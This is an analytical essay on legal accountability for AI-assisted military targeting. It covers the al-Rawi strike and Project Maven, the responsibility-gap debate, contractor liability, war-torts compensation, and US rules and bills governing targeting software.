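A state can break the law of war even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I and customary law, it is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and it must compensate for violations. Holding the state responsible does not require proof that a particular officer knew the building was a school. But if staff did everything feasible to verify a target and were still wrong, the state may not have broken the law either, because its duty is to take precautions.

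The United States has paid for mistakes without accepting legal responsibility. It gave China $28 million for the damage to its Belgrade embassy and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured there. In 1996, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who died on Iran Air Flight 655, in a settlement that ended Iran's lawsuit at the International Court of Justice. That court hears disputes between states and does not try individuals. Iran had sued partly under a 1955 friendship treaty. The United States has since ended that treaty, so Iran would now struggle to bring a similar case over Minab. The UN mission called on the United States to make full reparation, but its report is not binding.

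State responsibility also allows a lawyer to consider several strikes together. Azmat Khan obtained the Pentagon's civilian casualty files, which show the same kinds of error again and again. In *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), Khan and the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argue that armed forces use the word "mistake" as if it ended the legal discussion. They argue that predictable, recurring errors can put a state in breach of its duty to take feasible precautions, even when no single error is a war crime.

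Which precautions are "feasible" depends on what a force already knows. Suppose a bomb kills a family because planners relied on a picture that was four years old. The first time, the force might reasonably say that it had not foreseen the problem. After the tenth such strike, it knows that relying on old pictures kills people and that checking a new one takes half an hour. If it changes nothing, the eleventh strike is a breach even if the officer who approved it followed every instruction.

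One objection to Hathaway and Khan's argument is that a force making 10,000 strikes will repeat some errors however careful it is. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign made a similar point. Their argument is therefore strongest when the cause of an error is known and easy to remedy, as with old records, and weaker when the cause is neither, as with a person who walks into the blast area seconds before impact.

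Repeated error could also help to prove individual guilt, but only against people who knew about it. A general who has read ten reports on outdated records and approves another unchecked list is aware of the risk. Most of the Pentagon's files contained no lessons, so few officers would have learned of the pattern from them. The defence secretary and other senior officials decide how many people work on civilian protection. Lawfare argued after the Minab strike that the inquiry should examine whether Hegseth's cuts to this work had helped to cause the strike.

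## Tracing responsibility when software took part

To judge what officers knew about a target, investigators first have to find out where the officers got their information. The US military says it cannot tell whether AI helped to choose the target in a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in Iraq in February 2024.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

The details come from The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) and from Airwars, which investigated the case with the newspaper. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three US troops in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, al-Rawi heard a noise overhead and stepped out of his house. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him.

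Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify the night's targets.

The military acknowledged the death in stages. At the end of 2024 it reported that two civilians had probably died, but Airwars notes in its file on the strike that the military did not make clear whether they died in Iraq or Syria. In January 2025 it sent al-Rawi's family a two-line letter of condolence, and that July it confirmed the death of one man. One source lists al-Rawi among the "martyrs" of an armed brigade, but most say he belonged to no armed group. His brother Anmar says the family received no payment from the US military.

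A Central Command spokesperson told the journalists that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Central Command added that it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

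The first answer suggests that someone checked the records and found no AI, and the second that the records cannot show whether AI was used. Both can be true only if nobody recorded whether AI was used, in which case "no indication" is little evidence that it wasn't. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the military was evidently not keeping a record of how it had assessed its targets. The records may also exist and the spokesperson may not have seen them.

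AI may have had nothing to do with al-Rawi's death. If the car was a lawful target, Maven could have identified it correctly, and al-Rawi could have died because nobody noticed him beside it.

### The records an investigator would need

Six kinds of record would show what the software did and what people did with its output.

| Record | What it could show | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|---|
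| Software version and settings | Whether anyone had tested this version, and who set the threshold | Negligence, or recklessness if that person had seen bad test results |
| Input data | How old the pictures were, and what other evidence the force held | Negligence, if newer evidence was easy to get |
| Score | How strongly the program favoured its answer | Awareness of a risk, if the score was low and the reviewer saw it |
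| The reviewer's screen | Which facts and warnings the reviewer had in view | Knowledge |
| Changes made | Who altered a label, a score or a casualty estimate | Knowledge, or even intention |
| Time spent | Whether a real check was possible | Negligence, by the reviewer or by whoever set the pace |

A detector marks a parked van as a missile carrier, and the reviewer's screen displays a warning that two people are standing beside it. According to the log, the reviewer closed the warning after two seconds and approved the strike.

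The log proves that the warning appeared, but the reviewer may not have read it. A prosecutor would also want the reviewer's messages, or evidence that the reviewer routinely closed such warnings. If the reviewer deleted the warning before sending the file to the commander, that would be hard to explain unless the reviewer had read it. The same kind of log could clear someone by showing that they had watched an empty street for four minutes before a child ran into it.

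The military has to save these records at the time of the strike, because it may be impossible to recreate them later. Developers retrain detectors, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Air Force Times reports that Maven has used Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes. An investigator would need both the drafts and the military lawyer's edits, because a lawyer who approved 200 drafts in a row without changing a word was probably not assessing them.

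Storage is not a serious obstacle. If the records for one target take up 50 megabytes, those for all 13,000 targets struck in the first Iran campaign would take up 650 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. The disclosure helps an investigator only if it stays with the information when someone copies it into a target folder.

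### The responsibility gap

Suppose that the records were complete and showed that everyone had acted honestly and carefully. Some philosophers argue that learning machines will cause harm for which nobody can fairly answer. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this problem its name. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
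2. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything that a machine will do if it keeps learning during use.
3. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control.
4. It would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower learns from passengers' movements and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing the executive to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

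Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death, but he finds no suitable candidate here. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they could not foresee what it would do after learning from experience. The commander sent it into battle but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

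One reply is that the commander is responsible because he chose to use the weapon. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, comparing them to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shelling is responsible for shells that go astray. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command can also be used to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of the post. Somebody would then have to explain or resign, but a court could not convict an officer of murder because of such a promise.

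Another reply is that the gap mainly concerns criminal guilt. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) explains that contributing to an attack is not a crime without intent, knowledge or recklessness. But a state can owe compensation, and an army can dismiss an officer for incompetence, even if no one proves any of these.

Human organisations also produce such gaps without machine learning. Before the Minab strike, one analyst knew that the building was a school, and other people approved the attack. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that accountability gaps for mistakes in war are inevitable, with or without AI. The Minab case supports this view, because people could have connected the databases and acted on the alerts.

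*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also contends that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent assumption about the machine. The assumption certainly contains a tension, because the machine has to make enough of its own decisions to excuse its commander, but not enough to be responsible itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are in this position, since they choose whom to shoot but are too young to bear full moral responsibility.

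### What changes when a person approves the strike

For decision-support systems, the premise that nobody has control is much weaker, because a person approves the strike and could refuse. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his dilemma in the short to medium term. Matthias considers having an expert check a machine's output, but he argues that in more and more situations this is impossible or too expensive. Some machines work too fast for a person to supervise, and some have more information than the supervisor. One of his examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer, is meant for places with no expert. An army has experts and can hold each strike until one has checked the target. But it may not accept the delay, and an expert who sees less data than the program may miss its errors.

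The premise about prediction is partly true. Nobody can know in advance which of 1,000 recommendations will be wrong, but testers can estimate how many will be. A commander who knows that one name in five is wrong and approves the whole list has chosen to accept that risk. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will work correctly, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without such a guarantee. Prediction is harder if the software keeps learning during use, since earlier test results may no longer apply. A force can avoid this by keeping the software fixed during use and retesting it after each change.

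Sparrow adds that the problem can return even when people make the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other data into icons that mark each object as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong and the pilot has no time to check it, blaming the pilot seems unfair. But somebody decided to make the pilot depend on that icon. Similarly, an officer who limits reviews to 20 seconds is at least partly responsible for errors that reviewers could have caught in five minutes.

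### Operators, commanders, buyers and software makers

Suppose a program labels a minibus as a missile launcher, an operator confirms the label, and a commander approves a strike that kills 11 passengers. The operator, the commander, the official who bought the software and the company that made it could all be partly at fault.

The operator should check the target as well as the time and evidence allow. The treaty duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which may not include a junior analyst who only passes on a detection. The case against the operator is strong if she saw passengers boarding and said nothing, but weak if she followed instructions that allowed her only one blurred picture and 20 seconds. If she was merely careless, the most likely charge is again dereliction of duty. An inquiry may still focus on her because her name is on the approval, even if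 she had less control than anyone above her.

The commander must take feasible precautions, which should include setting a suitable threshold and allowing enough time for review. Command responsibility is of little use to a prosecutor when the operator was honestly mistaken, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. Human Rights Watch (2015) made a similar point about fully autonomous weapons, which cannot have the state of mind that a crime requires. A prosecutor would have a better chance of convicting the commander for his own conduct. If he had read a test report showing that the software often mistook minibuses for launchers and lowered the threshold anyway, the report would be evidence of recklessness.

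The procurement official should have had the software tested in conditions like those of the war and told its users about its limits. But if he signed the contract three years before the strike and knew nothing about this minibus, a war crimes charge against him would almost certainly fail. The families could not easily sue the US government over the purchase, because it is immune from suits over discretionary decisions and combat. The official is more likely to face discipline or questions from Congress.

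The software maker owes the military what it promised in the contract, and product liability law may also require it to protect other people from defects. A civil suit does not require a guilty mind, but American law gives military contractors a defence. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a Marine pilot who drowned in a crashed helicopter. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is immune from such claims if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of the dangers.

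In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to broaden contractors' immunity for work in war zones. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* concerned a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan by a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries in the attack, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the bomber. The court voted six to three to let the suit continue because the military had not ordered or authorised the conduct Hencely complained about.

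In the minibus case, much would depend on the contract. If the Pentagon specified the detection threshold and the company warned that the software would confuse minibuses with launchers, the company would probably be immune. If the contract required a warning whenever passengers were visible and the software gave none, *Hencely* would help the families. *Boyle* generally does not protect the maker of a standard commercial product. The terms of Palantir's contract would therefore matter in testing its denial of fault over Minab.

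According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, contractors may have to disclose more evidence in such suits. A court order could produce the kind of records missing in al-Rawi's case.

Foreign families would still face greater obstacles than Hencely did. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the makers of the Aegis system over design defects, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, citing the government's immunity for combat. *Hencely* weakens that precedent, but a company can still argue that the military made the decision to fire. The dissenting judges in *Hencely* warned that suits like it could expose sensitive documents and interfere with the conduct of war. Congress could also pass a law restoring contractors' protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against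 Military Contractor* (2026).

### War torts

Because each of these cases is hard to win, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay victims without requiring proof of individual guilt. A tort is a civil wrong for which a victim can claim compensation. Crootof uses "war tort" for a serious violation of the law of war for which the state is responsible, whether or not any individual committed a war crime.

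For autonomous weapons, Crootof recommends strict liability, under which the state would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Courts often apply the same rule to people who keep dangerous animals. Strict liability spares victims from proving who was careless inside a complex system. It also gives states a reason to use such weapons less often. If a state pays only for carelessness, it can double the number of careful strikes without paying for the additional accidents.

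The 2016 proposal would have done little for al-Rawi's family, because Maven is not an autonomous weapon and the strike may have been lawful. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extends the idea to lawful acts of war that harm civilians. Under that version, the family would have to show that an American strike killed him, which the military accepts, and nobody would need to establish whether the strike had used AI.

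The size of the payments would determine how much they changed a state's behaviour. Suppose an analyst's time costs $100 an hour, so checking 1,000 old targets for half an hour each costs $50,000. If the state pays $4,000 for each death (the average of the six American payments in Iraq in 2019), the checks must prevent at least 13 deaths to save money. If it pays $250,000, roughly what the United States paid for each Iranian killed on Flight 655, the checks save money by preventing one death.

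Crootof thinks states may be less reluctant to pay than to accept moral blame. The United States offered to compensate the families of Flight 655 soon after the attack but never admitted fault. The al-Rawi case is less encouraging, since the military could have made a payment without admitting fault and apparently did not.

States would also have to agree to let someone judge the claims. Crootof suggests a special tribunal at which independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims. The states that carry out the most strikes would have the least reason to join. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, propose a scheme that a state could set up by itself. They model it on the compensation American law has provided for 80 years to civilian contractors harmed by war hazards. Their scheme seems more achievable because it needs no treaty, although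 Congress would still have to approve the money.

Either scheme would give armed forces a financial reason to deny civilian deaths, which they already undercount, so someone outside the military would have to assess the claims. A scheme that pays without examining fault, including how staff chose the target, will not reveal errors in their software or records. Al-Rawi's family could receive the money and still not know why a missile hit the car, and the same error could kill someone else.

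## Rules and checks on the use of AI in targeting

Compensation cannot help people who have been killed, so the rules that apply before a strike matter more. American rules on AI in war are strictest for weapons that select their own targets. Few of these rules cover software like Maven, which recommends targets to people.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected, as when a missile homes in on a tank a soldier has chosen.

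The Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Admiral Cooper has said that humans will always decide what to shoot, but the Pentagon could change that practice without breaking its own directive.

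Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Some defensive weapons, such as supervised systems that protect a ship from incoming missiles, are exempt. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in "cases of urgent military need".

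In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Officials have since repeatedly declined to say which weapons have undergone it (DefenseScoop, 2023), so the public cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so it can cover a recognition program in one use but not in another. When the program runs inside an armed drone and points out launchers to the operator, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon and needs realistic testing. The directive does not apply to the same program on a headquarters computer, where it helps fill a target list, even though that list may affect far more strikes than the drone.

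On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon is not known to have published a new version.

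### Legal reviews and tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons, including autonomous and semi-autonomous ones.

It is unclear whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. A list of targets is not a weapon, but software that determines whom an army considers attacking arguably changes its method of warfare. Even if the article applies, Maven would probably pass a review, because people can use it lawfully. A Tomahawk missile would pass for the same reason. Neither review would include checking the file on the school in Minab.

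Testing rules are also looser for software that is not part of a weapon. The directive requires realistic tests of weapons, and new tests after their software changes. Kane and Chaudhry report that, for other AI, the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive any testing requirement not set by statute. They add that NSPM-11 calls for reliable AI but assigns no office or funding to ensure it. The board cannot waive requirements in the 2026 defence act, which directs the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI.

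In 2020, the Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for all its AI. One is that systems should be "traceable", with auditable methods and data sources. Even so, Central Command could not say whether AI had helped choose the target in the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

| Rule | Autonomous weapons | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Applies to the people using them | Applies to the people using it |
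| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, with exemptions and a waiver | No |
| Testing under Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Only as part of a weapon |
| Legal review of new weapons | Yes | Unclear |
| Ethical principles of 2020 | Yes | Yes |

### The civilian-harm plan

Some American rules apply to every strike, whether or not it involved AI. In August 2022, after criticism of its record, the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions for the department to finish by September 2025.

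Before strikes, specialists under the plan were to study where civilians lived and worked near likely targets and train planners to notice their own biases. They were also to form "red teams", groups that argue against a proposed identification. A recent picture would have been enough for a red team to dispute that the building in Minab was a naval one. After strikes, the specialists assessed reports of harm and collected lessons. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supported the regional commands, and a shared database was to hold the records.

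The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, although the report's appendix gives the counts as six and five. By the end of September 2025, the department had fully completed none. Some of the delay predated the Trump administration's cuts. Offices struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. According to Just Security, the Center for Civilians in Conflict had found similar problems under the previous administration.

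In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed abolishing or shrinking parts of the programme. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The steering committee no longer met, and one command had given up most of its specialists by March 2025. The Army ended funding for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to open in October 2025.

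When the findings came out in May 2026, the commander of the war in Iran said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them. A former head of harm assessments at the centre told the outlet that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

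Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may not be complying with its own policy. According to Army Times (2026), Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now". The Pentagon replied that it had appointed the official the law requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. It declined to draw up a compliance plan, saying that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

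There is also a military argument for the cuts. Deptula, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be very different. This is a reasonable objection to procedures that need hours of drone video before each strike, but a weaker one for fixed sites, which analysts can check in peacetime. Officials on the Joint Staff and at the commands told the inspector general that the cuts also put military objectives at risk, partly because attacks on misidentified targets waste munitions.

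### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can also restrict how armed forces use their software. In January 2026, the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic insisted on excluding the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

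Officials argued that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes. Their concern is reasonable because a commander cannot easily plan operations that depend on a tool its maker may restrict, and voters cannot remove a company's executives. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law has gaps, and a company is normally free to decline a contract.

The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both in court. In one case, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation and an order that had stopped agencies from using Anthropic's products, according to Hoodline (2026), which cites CBS News. The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. At a conference in September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the designation still applied because that court had not suspended it.

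By then the military had largely replaced Claude. In May it expanded the list of suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. Michael said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the overall move was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

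xAI's Grok was among the replacements. The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration that Grok had contributed to work in Maven behind strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026).

A supplier's refusal therefore has little lasting effect on the military unless its competitors also refuse. Refusals may also become harder to enforce. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that NSPM-11 bars companies from withdrawing a deployed model on their own, even over safety concerns. Neither of Anthropic's exclusions covered target lists, which Claude was helping to produce for the war in Iran.

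### Why a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Maven

A legal ban on fully autonomous weapons would leave the same gap, because it would depend on whether a person selects the target, and with Maven or Lavender an officer approves each one. An officer who approved 1,000 recommendations in a day without opening a file would still satisfy the ban. An army could also make a banned system comply by adding an approval button.

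In 2023, the United Nations called for a treaty by 2026 to ban fully autonomous weapons. Government experts were still discussing draft text and definitions in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No such treaty is in force as of the end of 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026), which has campaigned on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, treats the digital tools used in Gaza as a separate subject.

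The boundary is also unclear for weapons. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If one drone then finds a tank beside a farmhouse, it is hard to say whether the commander selected that tank.

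CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system. This would bring Maven under the directive, but it could also cover map programs and databases, and three senior officials could not examine every update to all of them. A workable rule would reserve the strictest review for software that strongly influences which targets people attack.

### Bills in Congress

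The House and Senate have each written rules for targeting software into their versions of the 2027 defence bill. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

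The Senate version would sort targeting AI into two tiers, each requiring a different level of human judgment. It would require realistic tests, training for personnel in how to question or override the software, and a register of failures. It would also forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and would allow no waiver. Negotiators have to merge the two versions, and the final votes usually come in December or January.

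Just Security finds that the proposals include little detail on how much time and information a reviewer needs. Under either version, an officer could still have only 20 seconds to review each target. The proposals also do not address the pace of AI-assisted campaigns or require a review of civilian harm to which AI contributed.

### Checks that would address known failures

More specific checks could prevent some of the errors in the documented cases or make them easier to trace.

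| Check | Failure it addresses | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates on target records | The outdated record at Minab | Moving targets and people |
| Minimum review time | 20-second approvals in Gaza | Errors in the evidence itself |
| A log for every strike | The unanswered questions about al-Rawi's death | It helps only afterwards |
| Independent testing | Detectors that fail in new terrain | Old records and rushed approvals |
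| A pause after grave harm | Continued strikes from an unchecked list | The first mistaken strike |
| Public reporting | Undercounted deaths and unknown error rates | Deaths that nobody investigates |

If each fixed site's record had an expiry date, an expired record would block a strike until someone compared it with recent evidence. Suppose one building in 100 changes its use each year. After ten years without checks, nearly 10 percent of the records would be wrong, whereas yearly checks would keep the average at about 0.5 percent. Checking 20,000 sites a year at half an hour each would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time analysts. The expiry period must run from the last comparison with new evidence, not from the latest edit. Because commanders bypassed the warnings before Minab, any override of the block should also require a named officer and a written reason.

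If officers had to spend at least ten minutes reviewing each target, 14 of them would need a 12-hour shift to review 1,000 targets. But an officer can wait ten minutes without checking anything, and one who sees only an outdated record will learn little from looking at it longer. The rule would work better if it also required the officer to open a piece of original evidence, such as a new image or the full report behind a summary.

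Logs would show whether officers followed these rules. A Senate bill by Mark Kelly would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions but, like the other bills, gives little detail on what the records must contain.

Testers should be independent of both the supplier and the office that wants to use the software. They should keep their test pictures secret so that developers cannot train on them. Testers need about 300 correct answers in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a system's error rate is below 1 percent. Testing ten combinations of terrain and weather to this standard would take about 3,000 labelled pictures. Software can process that many quickly, so the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models would leave enough time for testing if people had labelled the pictures in advance.

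Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for an autonomous weapon only if its error rate is no higher than a trained operator's. That is a sensible minimum, and Congress could also apply it to AI targeting recommendations, but the standard would not limit the number of strikes.

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that if there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the AI system involved must be suspended from comparable missions. An independent review would then begin, followed by a public explanation. Hudson notes that the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending AI systems when concerns arise about their reliability or legality. After Minab, US forces struck about 12,000 more targets before the April ceasefire.

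According to Hudson, Maven supported almost all the American strikes in Iran, so suspending all of it would have nearly stopped the campaign and removed tools that help staff avoid harming civilians. Pausing only strikes on fixed sites, until analysts had checked the sites' records against new images, would have suited the failure better. An enemy might fake evidence of harm to trigger a pause, so the decision to pause could rely on the military's own early findings. In the Minab case, those findings pointed to American responsibility within a week.

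### The cost of delay and disclosure

Officers can fairly object that checks can get people killed when a target is about to fire or move. Suppose a ten-minute check on 200 suspected launchers lets ten real ones escape, and each later fires a missile that kills two people. The delay leads to 20 deaths. If the check also reveals that four of the 200 were buses with ten passengers each, it saves 40 people. With fewer buses or deadlier missiles, the check could do more harm than good.

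A day's delay usually matters far less when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years. An exemption for imminent threats would therefore answer much of the objection, provided that commanders could not apply it to a whole target list. Commanders can also argue that striking many fixed sites at once at the start of a war prevents the enemy from recovering, which is a reason to check the records before the war begins.

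Secrecy has a similar justification. If the Pentagon published the terrain in which a detector fails, an enemy could hide its launchers there. The Pentagon would reveal much less by publishing how many civilians died in strikes that used AI, particularly if it waited a year, or by telling al-Rawi's family whether software had marked the car.

Members of Congress can receive classified answers that the public cannot. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections for civilians. Lawmakers could start by asking how many records on the current target lists have not been compared with a new image in the past year, and how often reviewers reject Maven's recommendations.
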